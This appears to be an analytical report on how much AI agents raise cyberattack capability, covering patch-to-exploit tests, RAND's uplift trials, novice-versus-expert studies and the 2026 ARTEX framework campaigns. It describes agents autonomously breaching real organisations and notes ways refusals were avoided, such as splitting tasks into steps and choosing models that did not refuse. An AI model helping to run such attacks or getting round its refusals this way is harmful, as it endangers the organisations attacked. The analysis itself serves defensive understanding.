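The companies that own the best models in these tests can refuse dangerous requests or suspend users. People can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer can't do either. Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports a test of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in November. Anyday Security gave the model only the official advisories and patches for flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel. The model achieved at least a reproducible crash on more than 200 of the flaws. Of the working exploits it built, 80% had no public counterpart. The median cost was $25.42.

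Anyday says it tried "hundreds" of flaws without giving the number, so readers can't calculate the model's success rate. The rate would be at least 80% if it tried 250 flaws, but could be as low as 22% if it tried 900. The company also doesn't say how many of the 200 successes were usable exploits rather than only crashes. The 80% of working exploits with no public counterpart would number 40 if there were 50 working exploits, and 120 if there were 150. Anyday has a commercial interest in impressive results because it markets ExploitTotal.ai, which shows whether AI can exploit a given flaw and lets verified defenders download the exploit.

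Of the model's successes, 80% were on flaws without public exploits, close to the roughly 74% of all 2025 flaws that had no public code or details. If the model had mostly been recalling public exploits, its successes should have been concentrated among flaws that had them. The comparison with all 2025 flaws is loose, since browser and kernel flaws may attract more or less exploit code than others.

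Anyday describes one success in detail. Its system, using GLM-5.3, built an exploit for a Linux flaw that had existed since 2018 and that developers fixed in June 2026. The exploit cost $48.65 to build and gives someone who already has limited access to a machine much greater control over it. An outsider would first need another way to get that limited access. An attacker would also need software like Anyday's to run the model, though someone could build that software once and share it.

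*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, by Lee (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, provides better evidence that GLM-5.3 can produce usable exploits. It reports that the model built working exploits for six releases of Firefox from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The exploits require only one click from the victim. Each cost about $1,000 to build, roughly 40 times Anyday's median, which is a more realistic price for a usable browser exploit. Mythos Preview's cost per success was similar, at about $1,400 (the cost of all its attempts on the 41 V8 flaws divided by its 18 successes).

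Even $1,000 is probably less than a person would charge for the same work. It would pay for 20 hours at $50 an hour, the rate that Fang and colleagues assumed for an expert. Few people could write a Firefox exploit in that time, and those who could would probably charge more. But neither Anyday nor Epoch AI reports having people try to exploit the same flaws, so the saving is a guess.

The exploits that Epoch AI tested are especially hard to defend against because the fix is public before the new version is released. Users can normally install a patch before an attacker finishes studying it, but in this case even someone who installs every update immediately is exposed.

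### How much work is left for people

Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026) describes a test on a wider range of flaws. The company's agents produced what it calls verified, working exploits for 2,183 of 3,029 published CVEs, or 72%. The median cost was $2.83 and the median time was 11 minutes. Quantro, which like Anyday has a product to promote, says that no people intervened and that a skilled researcher typically needs days or weeks for the same work.

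Quantro does not say that it kept public exploits from the agents, so the agents may have started from existing code in some cases. The flaws they exploited also seem to include an unusually high share that attackers target. About 11% were on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, whereas broader counts find that attackers exploit between 1% and 3% of all flaws. Flaws under attack are more likely to have public exploit code. The 72% therefore can't be read as a success rate for patches alone, and the rate for an average flaw might be lower.

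"No human intervention" also refers only to producing and testing the exploit. Loginsoft, a company that contributed data to the study, had analysts check the methods and findings. The announcement doesn't give the number of exploits they tested by hand or had to correct. An attacker would want to know this because an exploit that passes the agent's own test may still fail on a real system. If a quarter of the exploits failed that way, an attacker who couldn't repair them would still have plenty that worked, but might have none that worked against a particular company.

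### A system that attacked from patches

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) described a system, which Google called exploit_agent, that criminals had apparently built to turn patches into exploits automatically. According to Otto, several AI agents continuously compared widely used software before and after patches. When a fix appeared, the system identified the flaw it revealed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Some of its language models ran locally, so no AI company could cut off access to them.

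*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google found the system on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. The server also held tools for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells, programs that let an intruder control a hacked web server. One tool deleted other attackers' webshells. The victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google didn't name a group or a country.

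This is good evidence that somebody used the server to attack real organisations, but weaker evidence of how well exploits built from patches work. Google believes this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end, but did not disclose how many organisations the attackers broke into. The attackers could have stolen the data using exploits that the system wrote, but the server also had a password-guessing tool, and neither Otto nor Matthews links any theft to a particular patch. Google also said that some AI-generated exploits failed and that automated tools often leave traces that defenders can recognise.

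*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in August and September in which one person directed a few hundred agents at print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents used a cheap open-weight model to write exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier. They broke into the first victim in under four hours, and GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries. Ezra and Zhang don't say whether the agents worked from patches or had any public code to start from, but the agents did more than download and run a finished exploit.

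### What this does to the argument

When no exploit is public, the attacker's baseline is p00, the success rate of a person alone without public code. The agent's uplift is therefore p10 − p00. Examples A and B from the first section, with their invented numbers, show what happens as agents get better at writing exploits. In both, a person without code succeeds 2% of the time. An agent without code succeeds 15% of the time in A and 55% in B:

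| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval adds, if an exploit is public | 45 points | 5 points |
| Agent adds, if an exploit is public | 40 points | 40 points |
| Agent adds, if no exploit is public | 13 points | 53 points |

A more capable agent depends less on public repositories because it can usually write the exploit itself. This makes it more useful to an attacker when no public exploit exists, since the attacker would otherwise have nothing to download.

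How much the agent adds still depends on who is using it. A state agency or a wealthy criminal gang can already pay people to write exploits from patches, so its p00 may be high. Such attackers mostly gain speed and the ability to exploit more flaws at once. The agent raises the success rate most for people who could never have written the exploit themselves, provided that the agent can also do the rest of the attack.

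Attackers still need new exploits for some of the flaws they want most. In January 2026, a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs had used still had no public or commercial exploit, so those gangs had found some other way to get one. Agents could give less capable criminals the same option. Thousands of new exploits for obscure flaws might go unused, though, since attackers already ignore around 10,000 flaws from 2025 that have public code.

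The advantage may also be short-lived if somebody else soon publishes an exploit. Householder and colleagues found a median wait of two days among flaws that got public exploit code. In such cases, an agent that writes its own exploit on the first day saves its user only a day or two, though that can matter when defenders are hurrying to patch. Such an agent makes the most difference for flaws that would never have got public code.

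The PHP flaws of October 2026 showed that agents cannot exploit every patch quickly. When an agent can write its own exploit, downloading a finished one might save its user about $1,000 for a browser flaw but only a few dollars for a website flaw.

Keeping exploit code offline therefore gives defenders less time than it used to. Software makers and researchers can agree not to publish a proof of concept, and GitHub can take one down, but software makers must still release the patch to protect users. Open-source developers can still publish the fix and the new version at the same time, which shortens the period when attackers can read the fix but users can't yet install it.

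## The RAND trial with people and the later test with agents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Unlike the experiments with agents described so far, RAND's trial compared people with and without AI. The chatbots of 2025 made little clear difference. A few months later, RAND gave the trial's challenges to newer AI agents, which solved all of them.

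### The trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI, and the other half, the control group, could not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so they still had to carry out the attacks themselves. RAND sorted participants into skill tiers, from novices to people with technical backgrounds, some of whom knew some cybersecurity.

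The tasks were "capture the flag" (CTF) challenges, in which people break into a practice system and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish, and involved network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours.

Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, both tiers did somewhat better with it:

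| Effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | +18 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| Speed, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think the chatbots gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, without making them better at every later step. Help with the first step adds few completed attacks if a later step stops nearly everyone. That help could still matter outside the laboratory, where people can come back the next day. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

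Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed people down, so the trial probably understates what the same models could have done without refusing.

### What the control group could look up

RAND's summary of the trial doesn't specify whether the control group, which had no AI, could search the web or download exploits, so it is unclear which kind of uplift the trial measured.

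If both groups could use the web and exploits for the flaws were public, the difference between the groups is p11 − p01, the uplift when public code is available. If neither group had such code, the difference is p10 − p00, which may be larger or smaller. If only the AI group could look things up, by asking the chatbot, the trial would overstate the AI's uplift, because the difference would include the benefit of information that a search engine could have supplied.

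Even with unrestricted web access, participants may have had no exploit to download, because people who design CTF challenges often write new software with a deliberate flaw so that nobody can look up the answer. In that case, participants could still have found tutorials and general tools such as Metasploit, but not a finished exploit on GitHub.

So the trial is better evidence on whether a 2025 chatbot could guide an unskilled person through a whole attack than on how much AI adds when exploit code is public. It can't settle the second question.

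### What an insignificant result can rule out

A result is statistically insignificant when chance alone could easily produce a difference that large. The AI may still have had an effect, and in a small trial that effect may have been large.

RAND's summary gives the differences but not the number of people in each tier. If half of the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 novices. If 11 of the 39 without AI and 18 of the 39 with AI completed the easiest chain, the gain would be 18 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from −3 to +39 points. That range includes both no effect and more than a doubling of the success rate.

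With groups of that size, a true gain of 18 points would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten. RAND would have needed about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial is even weaker evidence that novices gain more than technical participants. The novices' gain was 13 points larger, but on the same assumptions the margin of error on that difference is about 30 points either way.

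The harder chains are more informative, although a comparison there wouldn't show a significant difference either. If about 78 people with AI tried a chain and none finished, the true completion rate would probably be below 4%, so AI is unlikely to have added more than 4 percentage points. A few people may have finished, which would make that limit a little higher. For those chains, under the trial's conditions, the results nearly rule out a large uplift from 2025 chatbots.

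The speed figures also cover only people who completed a challenge. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times would make the AI group look slower, and the trial would understate how much time AI saves.

A biology trial of about the same size had similar difficulties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of novices with AI completed a laboratory workflow, against 6.6% with only the internet. But when the researchers pooled their data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial found no significant effect, but it did not show that AI was harmless.

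### The same challenges, given to agents

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND tested Claude Code on the same challenges, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. People intervened only a little, to get around processes that had hung.

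RAND had no new human control group, so the comparison is with the people in the earlier trial. That is good enough for the harder chains, because almost none of those people finished them in eight hours, and a new group of similar people would probably not have done well enough to eliminate the agents' advantage. But RAND's researchers ran the agents, so the test doesn't measure uplift for novices. A novice might have trouble installing Claude Code or might not notice that a process had hung. Neither seems a large obstacle, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with the installation.

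It is harder to tell why the agents did so much better, because RAND changed three things at once. The models were newer, they could run tools themselves, and no novice was deciding what to ask them next. RAND didn't report testing Opus 4.6 as a chatbot with human participants, or GPT-5 as an agent.

Other tests suggest that both the model and the software around it matter. On *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark from the cloud security company Wiz, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 42% with one piece of agent software and 59.3% with Claude Code. But Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* that weaker models did about equally badly in every agent framework tested. Good software seems to help capable models much more than weak ones.

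The agents' perfect record may also be a clue to how difficult the challenges were. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which tested ten security professionals for comparison. Opus 4.6 solved about half of the tasks that take experts around three hours. An agent that fails half of such tasks would be unlikely to solve a whole set of them, unless it had several tries. RAND's chains would probably take an expert less than three hours, even though nearly everyone in the trial failed to solve them.

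In one solution, an agent also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning that agents could exploit systems that someone has only partly cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. What the earlier attacker left behind would then help an agent in much the same way as a public exploit.

### Whether novices can now exploit unpatched systems

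Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They argue that script kiddies used to need code from more skilled programmers even to exploit a known flaw, and that Claude Code can now write and run that code on demand. This changes little for flaws with a good Metasploit module, because script kiddies could already run the module.

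RAND's agents had an easier job than an attacker would. They were given a vulnerable machine, and they knew they had succeeded when they found the flag. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reports in *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* that agents solved 9 of 10 challenges, several of them for less than $1. When Irregular gave the agents a broader scope, they did worse and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Almost anyone could still afford a task that costs $2.50 instead of $1.

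Agents may find known flaws in real software harder to exploit than typical CTF challenges. Wiz finds that agents have more trouble exploiting published CVEs, and finding flaws in large codebases, than with its other challenges. Published CVEs are the relevant test because RAND's inference is about unpatched systems. Wiz also reports that a typical successful attack by an agent takes minutes and costs a few dollars, so an attacker can afford to rerun an agent that often fails.

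Nobody was defending RAND's machines. A real company might notice strange traffic, block the attacker and change its passwords. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) described tests against active defenders as scarce, and had agents attack and defend at the same time while keeping their own services running. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect and counter an attack, though they warn that such tests are complex, expensive and dependent on the defenders' skill.

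Newer models have since done well against harder practice networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

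This weakens the objection that agents succeed only because a puzzle designer left them a path to follow. But AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a novice could do with the public versions. A low-skilled attacker may have to get around refusals, or use an open-weight model that is some months behind.

The plausibility of RAND's inference depends heavily on the word "many". Most attackers failed to exploit the PHP flaws of October 2026 during the first week. With easier flaws, an agent needn't be very good to do a lot of damage. If a novice's agent could break into only 2% of 100,000 neglected servers with such a flaw, it would still compromise 2,000 of them. RAND's inference is therefore believable for easy flaws on unmonitored systems, although RAND's test didn't measure this. It is much less believable for a company with a competent security team.

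### Who gains the most

AI mainly creates new attackers if it helps novices most, and mainly makes existing attackers more dangerous if it helps experts most. Several other studies offer evidence on which group it helps most, but their results conflict.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied novices. They designed eight simple attack tasks and divided each into steps. AI models rarely refused requests made one step at a time, even when they recognised the safety concerns in a separate test. In the human trial, 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with model-written code and some with only the internet. With the code, they got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

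This study is closer to the comparison at issue than RAND's trial is, because its baseline explicitly included the internet. The help also came as code, so the study partly resembles giving someone an exploit. But a novice can get almost one step further and still not complete an attack.

A second analysis, which compared the tasks with one another, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, with an interval of 46% to 72%, where 50% would mean no difference. The group with the code did better in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 7% of the time.

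Weaker participants seemed to benefit most. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this improvement may be luck. The novices averaged fewer than three attempts each, so a low rank might reflect one bad attempt, and people who do unusually badly tend to do better next time even without help. Che and colleagues therefore have better evidence that the code helped novices than that it helped the weakest novices most.

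Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells training, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared 1,078 teams in a three-day competition with 36 challenges, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). AI agents assisted 120 of the teams, and 958 had only people. Elite teams with AI completed challenges 312% faster than elite teams without it, or about 4.1 times as fast. Lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

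The elite teams gained the most speed from AI, but it did less to increase the proportion of challenges they solved. Across all active participants, teams with AI had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as teams without it. Among the top 5% of teams, it was 1.7 times as high (27% versus 16%). Mid-level teams had their biggest advantage, 3.89 times, on challenges of medium difficulty.

These figures don't show the effect of AI, because teams weren't randomly assigned to use it. Teams that brought agents may have been more motivated or skilled to begin with, and many of the 958 human teams may have barely tried. Comparing teams by final rank can also mislead. If AI lifted most weak teams into the middle of the leaderboard, the AI teams left at the bottom would be those for which it worked badly, and they would look slow even though AI had helped most weak teams. The 12.5% figure is therefore poor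 evidence that agents hinder beginners.

Tang and colleagues studied how people used AI during a 24-hour university capture-the-flag (CTF) competition. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges for it, so nobody could look up the solutions. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and got an AI assistant, and 22 of these had little or no CTF expertise. The researchers read 2,299 chat messages. Experts gave the assistant more technical detail and got better results. Novices wrote vague prompts and often repeated the same request in the hope of a better answer.

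Skill with AI made up for some missing security knowledge. People who knew little about CTFs but had used AI on many security problems got competitive scores, while people with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. A few complete beginners used the assistant to learn what they needed and solved challenges they couldn't otherwise have attempted. All 41 participants had AI, so the study doesn't show who gained most from it. Only three participants counted as experts.

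Some of these gains may mean that people learn less. *Skill or Shortcut* (2026), from CyLab Security Academy, an education platform that runs student competitions, found that new competitors were arriving better prepared than in any of the previous six years. But students who returned after AI became widespread improved at nearly half the earlier rate. Someone who relies on AI for answers may be stuck when it fails. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed only one student with no hacking experience, so the study can't show how novices in general would do. Using an agentic offensive framework, the student could try many strategies quickly, but trust and dependence became concerns.

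### Why chatbots and agents may give opposite answers

Someone who uses a chatbot has to ask useful questions, recognise wrong answers and put the right ones into practice. Experts are better at all of this. An agent does much of it by itself, so the user's skill matters less. Here are some invented success rates for one moderately difficult attack:

| | Alone | With a chatbot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
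| Novice | 5% | 15% | 70% |
| Expert | 60% | 80% | 85% |

The chatbot adds 10 percentage points to the novice's success rate and 20 to the expert's, while the agent adds 65 and 25. A study of chatbots would therefore find that experts gain more, a study of agents would find that novices do, and both could be right. Measuring relative gains can also reverse the answer, since the chatbot triples the novice's success rate but raises the expert's by only a third.

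The university competition offers some support for this explanation. Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, in 12 combinations of software and model. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 possible points, enough for second place overall, in about a fifth of the time and for $96.32. They concluded that poor prompting often limited the human teams more than the models' reasoning did. Participants also complained about refusals, which the agents didn't run into in the same way.

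*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found much the same in biology. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models working alone often did better still. Adding an unskilled person to a capable model can make the result worse, so a trial that gives novices a chatbot may show little uplift even though the model could do the task. RAND's two studies together suggest the same, though the second used newer models.

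In RAND's trial, novices appeared to gain more from chatbots than technical participants did, though the difference could easily be chance. Who gains more may also depend on the difficulty of the task. Experts succeed at an easy task without help, so they have little room to improve, while novices fail at a very hard one even with help. RAND's easiest chain may have left novices more room to improve, and its harder chains left almost none for anyone.

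Hack The Box's results suggest the opposite, since its teams had agents and the elite teams still gained the most speed. But those agents may not have been ready to use. Tang and colleagues describe the competition as organised around teams deploying their own agents, which takes skill. Similarly, Anthropic has noticed that among people who misuse its models, the most durable sign of higher-risk users is the software they build around the model so that it can carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

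Experts also keep an advantage where agents fail, because they can take over and novices usually can't. Tang and colleagues found that people could manage some challenges that were hard for agents, such as those requiring a lot of interaction with the target. According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), AI systems still do better when skilled attackers use them, but increasingly need only minimal prompting. The essay compares them to the ready-made tools that first let script kiddies attack systems they didn't understand.

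## The 2026 attacks with ARTEX and similar tools

RAND ran its agents against undefended practice machines. In 2026, attackers also used AI against real organisations, and governments and security companies issued a series of warnings. The warnings cover old weaknesses, existing tools and a growing number of attacks. They contain less about exploits, because many of the attackers didn't need one.

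### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

In January and February 2026, a financially motivated, Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in some 55 countries with help from commercial AI services. These firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon, which reported the campaign on 20 February, judged that the attacker had limited technical ability.

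The attacker got in through management ports open to the internet and weak passwords with no second login check, not through a flaw in the firewalls, according to Amazon's CJ Moses, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the attacker used several AI services to carry out well-known techniques in every phase of the campaign. The attacker compromised an average of about 15 firewalls a day over 39 days.

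AI helped the attacker much less against better-defended systems. Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) reports that the attacker showed limited ability against "hardened" systems, whose owners had fixed common security weaknesses.

It is hard to tell how much AI added even on the easy targets. Password-guessing programs are much older than language models, and a low-skilled attacker can download one. Moses believes that AI helped an unsophisticated attacker work at scale, which is plausible, since somebody also had to keep track of hundreds of devices and decide what to do with each. But nobody knows how many firewalls the same attacker would have got into with a downloaded program and a list of common passwords. AI added little at this step if that number was 500, but a great deal if it was 20.

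### What ARTEX joins together

A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an agentic offensive framework, in July 2026. The developer is Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The developer said ARTEX was for authorised security testing within agreed limits. After reports of abuse, he withdrew the code on 8 October and denied responsibility for other people's crimes.

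The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a framework in which the user states a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn it into commands and run them with little further direction. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects one, such as Claude, GPT or a cheaper Chinese model. Attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and fairly capable, and which showed no obvious tendency to refuse when the work looked like a penetration test.

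The agents also run familiar tools. Le Fil IA's *Microsoft détaille comment des hackers soutenus par des États utilisent le framework* (2026), an AI-written summary of an analysis by Microsoft, reports that ARTEX introduces no new technique. It runs existing programs, including a network scanner, a tool for attacking databases, automated web browsers and Metasploit. Attackers could already download all of these, so ARTEX adds only the agents that operate them.

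Withdrawing the code didn't stop it from spreading. Copies stayed online, and a Chinese company, ThreatBook, sells a commercial version. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) describes a count of ARTEX control panels that users had left visible on the internet. Scans from June to 24 November found 8,427, of which 831 first appeared before the withdrawal on 8 October and 7,596 in the seven weeks after it. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers, and the news coverage probably attracted more of both. Still, the withdrawal evidently came too late to keep ARTEX from anyone who wanted it.

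Even a complete ban on ARTEX would leave attackers with many alternatives. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, both name Cairn and PentAGI as similar frameworks. Cairn is an open-source program that pursues any goal its user sets, even without instructions on how to reach it. The NCSC lists three more frameworks, and CISA lists another two.

### The autumn campaigns

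Google described an early attack of this kind on 8 September. A criminal who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems built a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and solved technical problems without a human operator.

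On 30 October, Google and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published defensive advice in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) in response to a run of highly automated intrusions. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), dated 5 November, describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for secrets that let a program log in to a company's systems. Agents then used that access inside the companies. A day later, Microsoft reported in *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) that a group it calls Storm-3358 had begun attacking financial organisations with ARTEX in October.

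The FBI issued its warning on 13 November and said malicious use dated back to at least August. In South Korea, attackers had stolen personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack affected customers of the ConnectWise Cloud Backup service. The FBI originally wrote that this attack had "enabled access" to the systems of more than 2,250 further organisations. Six days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted a version that refers instead to "attempted sign-ins". Attempted sign-ins can fail, so the number of victims could be far below 2,250.

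Greig also names Japanese financial institutions as victims, and reports Amazon's finding that groups linked to China were stealing keys for AI services. The groups used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys, so running an agent may have cost them almost nothing.

On 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). The next day, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups, some of them state-backed, that had used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing. CISA then announced that it had responded to many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators.

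The FBI reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access, or administrator-level control, in under three hours. These were presumably the fastest cases. The FBI doesn't give the typical time or the time attackers take without agents, so the figure doesn't show how many hours an agent saves. But a security team that reviews its alerts the next morning will be too late to stop an intrusion this fast. In December the FBI advised organisations to have systems cut off compromised accounts automatically and have people review the decision afterwards.

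### How often the attackers used exploits

For several of the year's campaigns, investigators have described how the attackers got in or tried to:

| Campaign | Method | Exploit for a catalogued flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls, January and February | Weak passwords | No |
| An agent's own choice of target, July | A severe flaw in the program n8n | Apparently, from public code |
| Print-management software, August and September | Exploits that agents wrote for two new flaws | Yes |
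| Criminals using Cairn, reported in October | Missing login checks, careless file uploads and similar faults | None known |
| Secrets on GitHub, reported in November | Login secrets that companies had left exposed | No |
| Google's exploit_agent case, reported in November | Exploits written from patches, and password guessing | Yes |

Three of the six involved exploits for catalogued flaws, and only the July case shows signs of an agent choosing from public exploit code. Unit 42 investigated that case, and UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* retells it. A Chinese-speaking operator sent an agent a single instruction and left it to work. The agent weighed how severe various flaws were against how widely people used the affected software, and chose "the n8n one with 258 stars". GitHub users give stars to projects they like. The n8n program itself has far more than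 258, so the agent was probably looking at a repository with an exploit for it.

This small sample is skewed towards careless attackers. Researchers could see so much in the July, Cairn and exploit_agent cases because the attackers had left their own systems open to the internet. More careful attackers might use exploits more or less often.

The FBI's November warning covers more incidents but doesn't count them by method. It lists 15 ways attackers using ARTEX gained access. Five involve passwords, stolen access or trust between organisations. The other ten are faults in websites and online services, such as a missing login check or a form that passes dangerous input to a database. None of the 15 entries names a CVE. Many such faults are in software that an organisation wrote for itself, so there is no CVE and nobody has published an exploit. In those cases, the agent has to find the fault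 and work out an attack. But ARTEX can operate Metasploit, so attackers probably breached some victims with public modules.

Todd argues in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that the attackers log in more often than they break in. The list only partly supports this. Two-thirds of its entries are faults rather than logins, but one entry about leaked passwords may account for more victims than several of the others together. The FBI's newest notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), is closer to Todd's view. ("Super intelligence" is the FBI's term for the AI in these attacks.) The notice describes attackers who combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control and who take over the accounts that programs use to log in to one another.

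The scarcity of exploits doesn't mean agents can't use them. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, including exposed credentials, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Some of these companies' models can write browser exploits, but agents, like people, have no reason to use an exploit when a password works.

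The campaigns that relied on passwords and misconfigurations would have gone the same way if Exploit-DB had been empty. They are evidence of what agents add to public tools and publicly exposed security mistakes. This is related to the question of what agents add to public exploits, because in both cases the attacker could already have had the materials and the agent did the work.

### Old weaknesses and more attacks

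In November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks, but it also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). CISA agrees in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that the frameworks change neither the techniques nor the vulnerabilities that attackers target, but says they increase the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes tried.

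Both claims can be true if attackers used to leave most weaknesses unexploited because looking for them took too long. Suppose a company has 200 systems reachable from the internet, and one is a forgotten supplier portal with a default password. An attacker with time to check only ten systems has a 5% chance of finding the portal, while an agent that checks all 200 will find it. The company is now much more likely to be broken into, even though the weakness and the tool that tests the password haven't changed.

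The incidents fit this explanation. The FBI says that ARTEX is especially good at exploiting systems such as supplier portals, mobile services and old programs, which get less attention than an organisation's main applications. The NCSC says that agents search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. It warns that they can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

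An attack's speed matters as well as its thoroughness. If a company's staff need a day to respond to an alert, an attack that takes a week gives them several chances to stop it, and one that takes three hours may give them none. Speed therefore partly offsets the main disadvantage of agents, their noise. The NCSC considers the current frameworks easy to detect, though it expects that future ones may be stealthier.

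The agencies do seem to disagree about skill. The NCSC compares against what a "typical" attacker can get hold of, while the FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run sophisticated campaigns. They differ largely because they use different baselines. ARTEX gives speed and coverage to someone who already uses Metasploit, but it gives a new ability to someone who downloaded Metasploit and never worked out how to use it, even though every tool involved was already on their computer.

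A week later, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), about AISI's test in which OpenAI's Astra models broke into a well-protected practice network. The publication is consistent with the November statement, which was about what attackers were actually using, mostly cheap models and known weaknesses. If attackers get models as good as Astra, the NCSC's reassurance that nothing is new could quickly become outdated.

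### More easy targets than attackers

Security writer Adrian Sanabria argues in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026) that there are far more easy targets than criminals have time to attack. Sanabria's example is the 2016 breach of Uber. Two criminals paid a programmer for a script that tested leaked passwords, and it found more than 100,000 that worked. They sorted the affected organisations by popularity, attacked Uber, and had time to use only one other set of credentials before their arrest, so over 99.99% of the working passwords went unused.

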